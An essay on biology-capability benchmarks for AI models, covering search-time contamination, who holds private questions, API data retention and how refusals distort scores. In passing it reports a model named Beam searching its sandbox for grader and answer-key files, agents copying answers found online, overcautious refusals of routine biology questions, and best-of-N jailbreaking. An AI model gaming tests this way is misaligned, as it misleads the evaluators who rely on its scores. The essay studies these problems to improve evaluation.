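In 2023 GPQA's searchers typed queries, opened pages and read them. A searcher in 2026 often finds an AI-written answer above the links without having asked for one. The Pew Research Center reported in July 2025 that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears, a finding cited by *BlindToChange* (2026), a study of AI agents. Google also offers AI Mode, which replies to a search with a written answer. *GISA* (2026) found it less accurate but much faster than agents built on language models, so using it is more like using an ordinary search engine. A rule against AI assistants was easy to state in 2023, but anyone repeating the procedure now has to decide whether a summary at the top of the results page counts as one.

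AI search agents are a larger change. In these agents, a language model writes a query, reads the results and decides what to look up next, repeating this until it has an answer. They have done well on questions meant to resist searching. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that a quick internet search would not answer, yet *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in Grok 4's score from 25.4% to 38.6% once it could use the web.

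Some of that rise might come from pages that appeared after the exam did. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by restricting three agents from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, to pages dated before each test's release. On Humanity's Last Exam, the restricted agents scored well above their no-search results but below their results with the full web. Useful material for many of the questions was therefore already online when the exam came out, and later pages raised scores further. The filter relies on the dates that Perplexity holds for each page, so a few later pages may have slipped through.

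GPQA's "Google-proof" label is out of date because a person with access to a leading model can get the right answer to nearly every Diamond question in seconds. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls the test "clearly saturated". The three searchers' findings about the web of 2023 are still true, but the label no longer means that an outsider with ordinary tools would fail.

Something similar has begun with VCT. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, answered 56.4% of the text-only questions in the July 2026 version without web access, so anyone with the hardware to run it can get those answers offline. This complicates measuring uplift, because an evaluator must decide whether to count existing models among the "other available means" against which a new one is compared.

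A test owner could keep the search-resistant label current by hiring new searchers every year or so and testing them twice, once with AI features switched off and once with whatever tools the public has. The first result would be comparable with results from 2023, and the second would show what an outsider can find now. If the test is private, however, the owner loses some control over who has seen the questions in the second condition, because an AI agent sends some of a question's wording to a model provider and a search company each time it searches for help.

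### Search-time contamination

A model with web access may also find the test itself. If a question set is public, a search for help with one question can return a page with both the question and its answer, which the model can copy. Han and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, call this search-time contamination. Unlike ordinary contamination, it happens during the test rather than during training. NIST, the US standards agency, names internet access as a common cause of such leaks and notes that they can affect a model released before the test existed.

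Han and colleagues measured how often this happened to Perplexity's agents on three public tests. They looked for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and counted a question as contaminated if an agent's sources included such a copy. About 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and about 1% of those in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, were contaminated. On GPQA the rate ranged from 1.9% to 4.2% of attempts, depending on the agent. In some cases an agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found online.

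To check that the copies caused the higher scores, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the contaminated questions again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Only about 3% of questions were affected, so this drop changes a score on the whole test by around half a point. That is enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked models on a leaderboard but not enough to make a weak model look expert.

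The true rate could be higher, because the check looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name and missed copies on blogs, in papers or on other sites. The rate could also vary a lot between products, as agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. GPQA's official copy on Hugging Face is behind an access gate, but other users had uploaded open copies.

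Wang and colleagues used a broader check on six medical tests. They distinguished between results that only pointed towards a test's files, pages with the question or its source but not the answer, and pages that had the answer too. They also looked beyond Hugging Face to exam-preparation sites and other places where people repost questions. Their main agent found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set drawn from medical entrance exams, and for about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, a newer and harder set.

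Wang and colleagues estimate that scores were inflated by up to 4%, with the highest figure on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They got that figure by comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions with its score on those where no search result pointed towards a test's files. For most of the affected questions, the agent had seen only a suspicious link, not the answer. Their tables show pages with the answer for only three of the 149 questions. Without those three, the agent's score falls from 24.8% to 23.3%, so direct copying accounts for about 1.5 points. The rest of the difference may reflect which questions happened to bring up such links.

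The same experiments help explain why search agents succeed. On MedXpertQA, web access raised the main agent's score from 28.5% to 40.6%, although the agent found the answer key for hardly any of the questions. Most of the gain must therefore have come from ordinary searching, which is not supposed to help with search-resistant questions.

Private questions avoid search-time contamination as long as no web page contains them. Wang and colleagues recommend private test sets for this reason, along with sealed test environments and records of every page an agent visits. An agent can't find VCT's answer key online, but it might find a forum thread describing the same failed experiment.

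### Retrieval or reasoning

An essay in the newsletter From the New World argues that GPQA tests specialised knowledge, although developers often present it as a test of reasoning. The set is designed so that clever people with research training fail even when they can search the web. If general reasoning were enough, the essay argues, they would have succeeded. A high score therefore shows that a model can retrieve information in very narrow fields that search engines do not deliver. On this view GPQA is useful, but it gives no grounds for claiming that models reason better than people.

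Vals AI takes the opposite position and describes the questions as requiring deep understanding and reasoning rather than recall or search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* uses Diamond for the same reason, as a source of problems that need several steps of scientific reasoning. Neither offers evidence for the description, but a searcher can find every relevant fact and still fail to combine them. One commenter on the essay, who has a PhD in organic chemistry, suspected that most chemists with a PhD would miss the answer to its example question unless they wrote out all the variants of the molecules involved, which a search would not do for them.

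In Han and colleagues' experiments, the most thorough agent roughly tripled its score on Humanity's Last Exam when it could search the web, but the agents' GPQA scores barely changed with search. So the agents were not answering GPQA by looking things up during the test. This does not refute the essay, because a model that learned the facts in training can recall them. The questions have been available since 2023, so it may even have learned the answers.

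Broad knowledge, without extended reasoning, seems to have been enough for models to beat individual specialists under VCT's scoring. SecureBio notes that models had already overtaken the typical virologist when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in autumn 2024.

An open-book version of the search test could show whether a question mostly tests knowledge or the ability to use it. The test's makers would give outsiders the specialised facts an expert would bring to the question. If the outsiders could then answer it, it was mostly testing knowledge, and if they still failed, it was testing what to do with that knowledge. For someone stuck on a known laboratory problem, it makes little difference which of these a model supplies. The distinction matters for a problem nobody has written about, because a model that had only retrieved its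 answers would have nothing to retrieve.

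## Who holds the questions and under what terms

Owners of dangerous capability tests have two reasons to keep questions private: to prevent contamination and to avoid spreading hazardous know-how. SecureBio gave both reasons to the specialists who wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It told them it had internal procedures to keep the questions out of training data, and that it put a high priority on compartmentalising the information because biological methods can be sensitive.

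These reasons require hiding the questions from different people. Protecting the scores means keeping the questions from anyone who assembles training data, above all AI developers, while limiting the hazard means keeping them from people who might misuse them. Giving them to a developer adds little hazard, since the developer already has a model that may know the answers. Once most models score near the maximum on a test, its scores hardly need protecting, but a hazardous answer key remains as hazardous as before.

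For VCT, protecting the scores is probably the stronger reason to restrict access to the questions, because SecureBio left out material it judged too hazardous. The hazard matters more for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), whose questions concern pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

Test writers can also remove some of the hazard when they design a test. Meta's specialists wrote questions about "proxy agents", organisms that resemble dangerous ones but can do less harm. Reflection AI, which built the Beam model, commissioned a marking scheme for plans to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and the experts who wrote it left out several key indicators so that it would not help an attacker. Both choices make the test a less direct measure of the dangerous skill.

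### Who can see the questions

Anyone can read GPQA, the graduate-level science set, because open copies exist alongside the gated official one. About 105 of its 448 questions are on biology, according to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, is also public, as is LAB-Bench. Publication lets outsiders recheck the answers, and the audits that found errors in GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam depended on it. It also risks contamination, because published questions can end up in models' training data. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025 leading models had little room left to improve on most publicly described biology tests, with VCT the exception. VCT was also a harder test, so keeping its questions private may have had little to do with the difference.

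SecureBio at first intended to keep its questions from developers. In its guidance for question writers, it named government agencies and non-governmental organisations as the main audience and said the underlying data would "remain partitioned" from the companies building the models. It reserved the right to publish none or only part of the test, or to give access on conditions that depended on who asked.

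SecureBio has since changed course. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *2025 in Review* that it was licensing its evaluations to several leading developers so that the tests would inform real decisions. The change makes sense, because a test that no developer can run has little influence on what developers release. But the scores are now only as trustworthy as the licensees' precautions, such as separating the staff who run the tests from the staff who build the training data.

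Access is not limited to developers. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* announced a preprint that reports how 27 models from all the major companies scored on the text-only part of VCT and seven other biology tests. The best score on the VCT questions had risen more than fourfold in three years.

SecureBio also offers developers BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones. A model should refuse 398 of these prompts when they come from members of the public. Contamination would work differently here, because a developer could train its model to refuse those 398 prompts while it still answered similar requests in other words. Its score would then make the model look safer than it is.

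SecureBio sets stricter terms for one test, ABLE, which measures whether an AI agent can use specialised biological AI models in a protein-design workflow that could enhance a human pathogen. SecureBio's executive director, Ben Mueller, wrote in July 2026 that the organisation deliberately keeps ABLE for independent assessment and does not offer it under open licensing. SecureBio itself ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers therefore see the results but have no copy of the test to train on.

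An owner can also share most of a test and hold back the rest. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the held-out ones, the shared questions may have reached its training data. This check catches only large leaks. Suppose a test has 100 shared and 100 held-out questions of equal difficulty, and a model can answer half of them without having memorised any. Chance could produce a gap of about 14 points between its scores on the two sets, so the model would have to memorise more than a quarter of the shared questions for the gap to be larger than that.

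World Class Biology (WCB), SecureBio's test of very rare expertise, shows no sign of a held-out part. Reflection received 96 questions in what it calls the "shared release", and SecureBio reports the same number for the version it ran itself.

Government institutes also hold questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has its own biology and chemistry sets, and because it has no model to sell, it has no commercial motive for a low score. It has sometimes been secretive about its results as well as its questions. Ho and Berg point out that its May 2024 evaluations covered five models from major companies without naming them. Governments also buy tests from outside organizations. SecureBio has a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is part of another contract to deliver biology evaluations for the EU's AI Office.

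### Tests that developers own

Some developers own the tests they use on their own models. OpenAI holds its tacit knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench, and Meta holds the BioKnowledge Proxy and the BioProtocol Proxy. Each company commissioned the questions, ran them and reported the scores.

For the BioKnowledge Proxy, specialists listed laboratory workflows relevant to the stages of an attack, from obtaining an agent to processing it. They matched them to proxy agents and then wrote questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The test has 200 multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and 100 with several. The BioProtocol Proxy has 400 questions based on 60 full-length protocols for 15 proxy agents, in which the model must predict or correct a sequence or find a missing step.

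The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores on these tests for Meta's Code World Model and three other open-weight models, one of them also from Meta. Code World Model scored 69.5% on the BioKnowledge Proxy's single-answer questions and 28.7% on those with several answers. The report compares the models with human experts on SecureBio's tests but gives no human score for Meta's own two tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether 69.5% is high or low, only that it is slightly below the other three models' scores, which ranged from 71.1% to 76.5%.

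Companies rarely run these tests on rivals' models. Ho and Berg complain that the public seldom learns how one company's model does on another company's test, except for publicly described tests that leading models already do very well on. Meta could test open-weight models on its questions because anyone can download those models. To test a closed model, it would have to send the questions through a competitor's API, which might expose them to that competitor.

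### Reflection's tests of Beam

Reflection, for example, ran four question sets licensed from SecureBio on Beam and twelve other open-weight models, asking every question three times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the version of each set, which matters because SecureBio revises them.

| Test | Release | Questions used | Human reference | Beam | Highest score among the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
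| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 21 August 2025 | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World Class Biology (WCB) | 27 February 2026 | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 9 July 2026 | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, version 2 (VCT-V2) | 24 July 2026 | 107 of 279 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |

The human reference scores mix medians and averages. SecureBio reports that 33% on MBCT and 31% on HPCT are above the median expert's score, while 14% on WCB is above the expert average. Experts also answered only questions matched to their own fields, sometimes very few. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on WCB, the only specialist who matched or beat the model had answered two questions.

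Beam's lead over the human references is far too large to be chance, but its rank among the models is less certain. On HPCT's 100 questions, each asked three times, Beam came first with 61% and GLM-5.2 second with 60.7%, a difference of one answer in 300. On VCT-V2, Beam was 4.4 points behind GLM-5.2. When Meta tested four models on the 101 text-only questions of the original VCT, the margins of error were 6 to 8 points either way, so a 4.4-point gap on 107 questions is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is better.

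Models answer WCB questions in their own words, so Reflection had a panel of three models compare each answer with SecureBio's reference explanation and marking scheme, and the majority decided the grade. The graders, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, were also among the 13 models being tested, so each helped to mark its own answers and those of its competitors. The majority rule limits the effect, since one lenient grader can't pass an answer alone.

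A developer can also disclose the answer key to another company during grading. All three graders are open-weight models, so Reflection could have run them on its own machines. But it used another model, described only as a "frontier model", to judge whether WCB answers were refusals. If another company hosts that model, that company received at least Beam's answers.

The model being tested may also look for the answer key. During ABC-Bench, SecureBio's set of agentic tasks, Beam searched its isolated computer environment for filenames that suggested graders, marking schemes or expected answers. It found nothing useful because the environment did not contain the grading material.

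A developer that runs a test itself also chooses how to treat refusals. On MBCT, VCT and HPCT, Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers and did not report them separately. SecureBio reports refusals and also scores each model on only the questions it answered. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, so Reflection's method would make both look much less knowledgeable than they are. Reflection did tally refusals on WCB, where Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and excluding those refusals raised Beam's score from 37.9% to 39.8%.

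In April 2026, SecureBio ran its own test of GPT-5.5, asking each question at least ten times with the API's biological filters switched off for that week. The newer of two unreleased versions scored 56.2% on MBCT, 53.2% on WCB and 64.7% on HPCT. Beam's scores were about 8, 15 and 4 points lower, but the comparison is rough because the grading and possibly the HPCT questions differed.

Reflection concluded that Beam adds no material biological risk beyond that of comparable open-weight models. The question scores support a narrower claim, that Beam knows about as much as its competitors. Comparing models is a sensible use of a private test, because errors in the answer key affect all of them and mostly cancel out. But a relative standard gets looser as models improve, because each release has only to match those already available. When Meta used the same reasoning for Code World Model, the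 best of its three comparison models scored 40.7% on the text-only part of VCT. Reflection's best comparison model scored 56.4% on the new version.

Because Beam is open-weight, SecureBio or any other licensee could repeat the tests without Reflection's cooperation. Checking a closed model's score requires the developer's API, and reproducing a pre-release test also requires the developer to switch off its filters.

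### Why SecureBio reissued VCT

SecureBio replaced VCT in July 2026. Mueller did not say why when announcing the successor, and neither did Reflection in its account of using it. The plausible reasons are errors in the old questions, scores that had become too high, or a leak.

The total number of questions fell from 322 to 279, with image questions down from 221 to 172 and text-only questions up from 101 to 107. SecureBio must have dropped at least 49 image questions, though it may have rewritten a few of them without the picture. At least six of the text-only questions must be new or converted from image questions. Beyond that, the counts are consistent with anything from keeping all the other questions to replacing the whole set.

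The smaller total is consistent with an effort to correct errors. SecureBio already knew that models' answers consistently disagreed with some answer keys, and rechecking would normally mean removing questions that could not be repaired. Donoughe also reports that scientists overestimate how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics, which would make some keys hard to defend when rechecked.

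High scores could also have prompted the change, though models were still far from a perfect score on VCT. Anthropic had called the test saturated in 2025 because its model beat the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score was then 43.8% and it was implausible that half the questions were faulty. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had before it. Comparing models with virologists therefore no longer distinguished the strongest models from one another. If SecureBio meant to restore that comparison, the new version failed to do so, because several open-weight models more than doubled the experts' score on its text-only part within months.

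There is no public evidence of a leak. SecureBio could check for one by running models from before July 2026 on both versions. If their scores fell sharply on new questions of equal difficulty, the old questions were probably in their training data. Error correction is the most likely explanation on the available evidence, but only by a small margin.

### What secrecy costs

An outsider who reads that Beam scored 52% on VCT-V2 has to trust SecureBio's answer key, Reflection's way of running the test and the claim that the questions matter to someone attempting harm. Outsiders can't check the key unless SecureBio gives them the questions, and a licensed developer has little reason to publish any errors it finds in the key.

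More broadly, Ho and Berg found that developers described many of their tests in too little detail for readers to know what the tests measured. One example is Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, but Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. It also did not publish the marking scheme.

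Ho and Berg treat VCT more favourably. Its questions are private, but SecureBio has published how it made the test, how people scored and what some of the questions look like. Ho and Berg therefore count it among the publicly described tests, and they consider it much more informative about risk than the public sets. They give less credit to OpenAI's unpublished tacit knowledge test, partly because readers know less about it. This suggests that a test owner can answer much of the complaint without releasing the questions.

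The argument for secrecy is that details about dangerous capabilities could help attackers. Ho and Berg accept this for some details, such as a marking scheme for weapons plans, but reply that developers also leave out details that would teach an attacker nothing. These include the range of possible scores, how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model and whether the people probing it were experts. Ho and Berg also point out that the right amount of disclosure depends on the audience, since a government deciding whether to intervene needs more detail than the public does and can receive it confidentially.

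SecureBio has partly met the complaint. It runs a public dashboard with all its model scores, covering more than three years and nine companies. It calculates every score with the same procedure and settings, so readers can compare models without worrying that one developer used a more generous method. The dashboard is also meant to show when a test stops distinguishing between models. Marshall and colleagues describe BioTIER's topics and categories and print sample prompts. But readers still can't check an answer key, and they have to trust SecureBio that the questions are relevant and correct.

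According to Mueller, all the leading AI companies and all the major government AI agencies work with SecureBio. A flaw in one of its tests could therefore affect the risk assessments of several developers and governments at once, and each might take the others' similar results as confirmation. SecureBio also earns money from developers whose models it tests, through licences and paid projects. Nothing suggests that this has softened its findings, and its report that GPT-5.5 beat all the human experts on VCT was inconvenient for OpenAI. But keeping the questions private makes it harder for outsiders to rule out such an influence.

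Independent specialists could check a sample of the answers under a confidentiality agreement. If a panel of virologists who had never worked on VCT answered 60 of its 279 questions, discussed each one and found six answer keys wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 5% and 20%. Even that wide range would show that VCT has more reliable answers than the biology and chemistry part of Humanity's Last Exam, if the estimate that 29% of the answers there are wrong or misleading is right. SecureBio could publish the rate without publishing any questions, and its original terms already allowed it to give outsiders conditional access.

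## What a developer can see when private questions pass through its API

Licences and confidentiality terms cover the copies of a test that its owner shares on purpose, but testing a closed model also gives the questions to the model's developer. A closed model runs only on its developer's servers, and outsiders reach it through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests and receive replies. Even if SecureBio refused to license VCT to a developer, it would still have to send that developer all 322 questions to measure the developer's model.

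### The path of one question

A program on the evaluator's machine reads the question from a file, adds instructions about the form of the answer and sends this prompt to the developer. For a VCT question, the prompt contains the scenario, the four to ten statements from which the model must choose and often a photograph. The list of correct statements stays on the evaluator's machine, where the program compares it with the model's reply.

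On the developer's servers, software called a safety classifier checks the prompt for signs of misuse and can block it or pass it to the model. The developer normally stores the prompt and the reply in a log for a set period, sometimes with the classifier's output. If the classifier has flagged the exchange, an employee may read it. A developer that wanted to train on the question could copy it from the log.

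The developer therefore always receives the question. Whether it also receives the answer key depends on how the evaluator marks and reports the answers.

| What the evaluator does | What the developer learns about the answer key |
|---|---|
| Marks the reply on its own machine | Nothing beyond the model's own answer |
| Sends the reply to an AI grader hosted by the same developer | The reference answer or marking scheme |
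| Uploads the whole test to the developer's hosted evaluation service | Whatever the uploaded file contains |
| Reports which questions the model got right | The full key to those questions, under exact-match scoring |
| Reports only an overall score | Almost nothing about any single question |

AI graders are hard to avoid when a model answers in its own words, and SecureBio uses one for a planning task in ABLE, its protein-design test. An evaluator can keep the marking scheme from other companies by running an open-weight grader on its own machines, an option Reflection had when it tested Beam.

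Question-by-question results can also reveal the answers. VCT marks a reply correct only if it matches the key exactly, so a developer that knew which replies were correct would know the key to those questions. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, so these results would have given OpenAI the key to about half the test. SecureBio reports only summary statistics to developers for this reason, and it does not share the solutions to tests that it holds and runs itself.

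A developer without the answer key still has its own model's replies, but training on them would mostly reinforce the answers the model already gives, including the wrong ones. To get the correct answers, the developer would have to hire virologists.

### Storage under the ordinary terms

Since March 2023, OpenAI has promised that data sent to its API is "not used to train or improve OpenAI models" unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps prompts and replies in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

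Some features store another copy. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its interfaces for querying models, saves replies for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Uploaded files, batches of requests and tests on its hosted evaluation service remain stored until the customer deletes them.

Evaluators can ask for zero data retention, an agreement that the API provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. OpenAI grants it only to customers it has approved, and excludes batches, file uploads and hosted evaluations. Asking each VCT question ten times takes 3,220 requests. An evaluator might naturally submit these as a batch, which would leave the questions on OpenAI's servers despite the agreement. Even with zero retention, OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags, though a photograph of a cell culture is unlikely to be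 flagged.

Anthropic's terms are similar. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services", and the standard storage period for the API is 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?* Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists two exceptions to the ban on training: customers can opt in, and they can send feedback. Evaluators could trigger the second exception by accident, because reporting a strange reply to a test question as a bug gives Anthropic permission to train on the exchange. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

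These promises are stronger than those that applied to many earlier tests. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of researchers who had sent test questions to models through services whose terms allowed the provider to use the data to improve its models. An evaluator who uses the API under current terms avoids that problem but cannot check that the developer keeps its promise.

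### Models that require storage

Zero retention has become harder to get for the models that evaluators most need to test. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day storage for its Covered Models, whose capabilities create a higher risk of misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5 to 5.2 of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. The requirement applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, it "supersedes any modified retention commitments", including zero-retention agreements customers had already signed.

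Anthropic says it requires data retention because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Software that judges each request separately and then discards it cannot detect this pattern. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an Anthropic risk report in which the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose real risks to its business.

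OpenAI agrees about the problem but chose a different remedy. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for misuse across related requests while the stored data stays with the customer, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic has since announced a comparable scheme in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's software sends its warnings to them without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications. It is unclear whether testing a model for dangerous capabilities would qualify, and the offer does not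 cover Mythos.

Schemes of this kind would suit a test owner because the lasting copy of the questions would stay in its own account. The developer's software would still process every question, and the test owner would have to trust the developer's description of what that software passes on. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

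### When a classifier flags a question

Test questions about pathogens are more likely than ordinary requests to look like misuse, especially when evaluators send many of them repeatedly. An account that sends a hundred questions about dangerous viruses, ten times each, produces traffic much like that of an attacker retrying a request until it works.

Anthropic keeps flagged prompts and replies for up to two years, about 24 times as long as it can keep unflagged ones, and the classifier's scores for up to seven years. For Covered Models, Anthropic's employees cannot read stored conversations by default, but a small set of approved reviewers can read flagged content. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do. OpenAI's terms for ordinary API customers set no limit on how long it can keep content to prevent harm.

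Flagged test questions could also help to train safety classifiers. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explicitly allows the company to use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team. The commercial terms contain no such exception, and on a plain reading their ban on training covers classifiers too. OpenAI's promise not to "train or improve OpenAI models" can reasonably be read the same way. An evaluator who pastes a private question into the consumer version of Claude therefore has weaker protection than one who uses the API.

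Training a classifier on a VCT question would make the classifier more likely to block that question in future. This would lower the main model's score without changing what the model knows or can do. On BioTIER, which rewards refusals of dangerous prompts, more blocking would raise the score.

Anthropic may also anonymise a customer's data for research or statistics and keep it for longer, if the customer's contract permits. Anonymising protects a customer whose prompts contain names or business details, but it doesn't protect a test owner, because a private question is just as useful in training data without the name of the organisation that sent it. An evaluator should check that its contract rules this out.

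### Refusals and special access

Safeguards also affect the score. A content filter separate from the model can block a request, or the model can refuse to answer. A developer can switch off the filter for one account, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. Refusals come from the model's training, so removing them takes a different version of the model. SecureBio asks developers for versions without either safeguard, because someone might get around both.

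With the filter off, GPT-5.5 refused no questions on VCT and 0.1% of those on HPCT, the test on dangerous human pathogens. Earlier models had refused between 35% and more than 90% of the questions in some sets. Claude Opus 4 refused over half of the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, even though it covers routine methods.

An evaluator can count refusals as wrong answers or leave them out, and neither gives the model's true ability. Suppose a model refuses a fraction *r* of the questions and gets a fraction *a* of the others right. If it had answered everything, its score would lie between

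(1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*.

On World Class Biology, GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions and scored 63.2% on the rest, so its score on the whole test could be anywhere from 53% to 69%. SecureBio's corrected score of 63.2% assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused. That may be wrong, because models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. When a model refuses 90% of a test, the range is 90 points wide and the corrected score is based only on the tenth it answered.

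A model can refuse and still give part of the answer. On ABLE, GPT-5.5 often said it could not help, then proposed a harmless alternative that contained part of the solution. In one task, every attempt included a refusal, yet the model still scored points. In an ABC-Bench task on evading the screening of DNA orders, it partly or completely refused in 23% of attempts but typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. Excluding such attempts discards evidence of ability, so evaluators have to read the replies as well as count the refusals.

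Testing the public version of a model can measure a different model. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the consultancy Forrester, reports that safeguards on Fable 5 can block biology and chemistry queries and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, but a virology test would presumably trigger it much more often. Unless the evaluator records which model wrote each reply, its score could mix the two.

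Testing the public version of a model shows what an ordinary user can get from it. To find out what the model knows, an evaluator needs special access, which only the developer can grant. Rajore and colleagues note that model owners may find it hard to pick out test questions from the rest of their traffic, but special access makes this easier. When SecureBio has a week's access with the biological filter off, OpenAI knows which account is SecureBio's and can assume that nearly everything it sends belongs to a test. This would make it easy for OpenAI to keep the questions out of its training data, or to collect them.

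The evaluator also depends on the developer for future access. SecureBio has rules to limit the pressure this creates, though they do not require a developer to grant access again. It accepts no funding that depends on results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from its reports, but not unfavourable findings. It also promises to say publicly when its access was too limited for a proper assessment.

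### Fifty runs

Evaluators test new models constantly, so the same private questions pass through the same API many times. Each run risks exposing a question to someone who could put it into training data. If each run had an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in *n* runs would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% after ten runs and 39.5% after fifty.

But the runs are not independent, because one policy and one set of computer systems govern all of a developer's API traffic. If the developer keeps API data out of training, it keeps out the fiftieth run as well as the first. If an engineer connects the logs to the training data by mistake, every run in the logs leaks together. A better model gives the developer's system a probability *π* of having a fault, and gives each run through a faulty system a probability *q* of exposure:

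P(exposure in *n* runs) = *π*(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

The table compares four cases in which a single run always has a 1% chance of exposure.

| Assumption | 1 run | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run independent | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 20% chance of a fault that exposes 5% of runs | 1% | 8.0% | 18.5% |
| 5% chance of a fault that exposes 20% of runs | 1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 1% chance of a fault that exposes every run | 1% | 1% | 1% |

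Nobody outside the developers knows which row is closest to the truth, and the 1% is only an illustration. The more correlated the risks are across a developer's runs, the less each extra run adds to the total risk. Testing models from more developers raises the total faster, because each developer has its own systems. If nine companies each carry an independent 1% risk, the combined risk is 8.6%.

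Repeated testing does add risk in another way, because it keeps questions in the developer's logs for more of the year, and a fault could expose whatever is there that day. If a developer deletes logs after 30 days, questions sent once a year are in them for 8% of the year, but questions sent every two weeks to test new versions are there all year. A single run can have the same effect if a classifier flags the questions, since Anthropic may then keep them for two years.

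Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, take a stricter view and treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone has sent it to a model over a network. They argue that a private test relies on providers not to change their policies, and on every researcher who handles the data to follow those policies without error. Most of them work at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that runs AI competitions, and they recommend competitions as the alternative, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their rule overstates what has happened to VCT, since a question in a log that nobody copies does no harm. But it is about right for what an owner can prove, because once a developer has received the questions, the owner can no longer show that they stayed out of training data.

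### Choosing a version by its score

A developer can benefit from a private test without storing any of its questions. Suppose it runs ten versions of a model on VCT and releases the one with the best score. Part of that version's lead may be luck in which questions the test contains. On 322 questions, the score of a model with a true ability of 50% has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the ten versions were equally able and their luck were unrelated, the best score would be about 4.3 points too high on average. Versions of the same model get many of the same questions right, so the real distortion would be smaller.

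A developer that wants to avoid extra restrictions might instead release the version with the lowest score, which would make the released model look a few points less capable than it is. That could matter when a score is close to a threshold, such as the 36.4% OpenAI set for TroubleshootingBench. But if that version actually knows less about viruses, releasing it is also safer.

A developer learns much less about the questions by choosing among a few model versions than by training on the questions. Picking one of ten versions conveys at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The answer to a single VCT question with four statements has 15 possible values, or 3.9 bits. One such choice therefore gives the developer less information than the answer to one question would, though it could make many such choices over several years.

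Earlier experience with repeated testing is fairly reassuring about how models rank, but a safety threshold depends on the score itself. Sculley and colleagues cite research on ImageNet, an image-recognition test that thousands of papers have reused. When researchers wrote a new version of the test, the models ranked in nearly the same order. Researchers studying Kaggle's competitions found that scores on the public part of a test, which teams could check repeatedly, predicted the ranking on the hidden part well.

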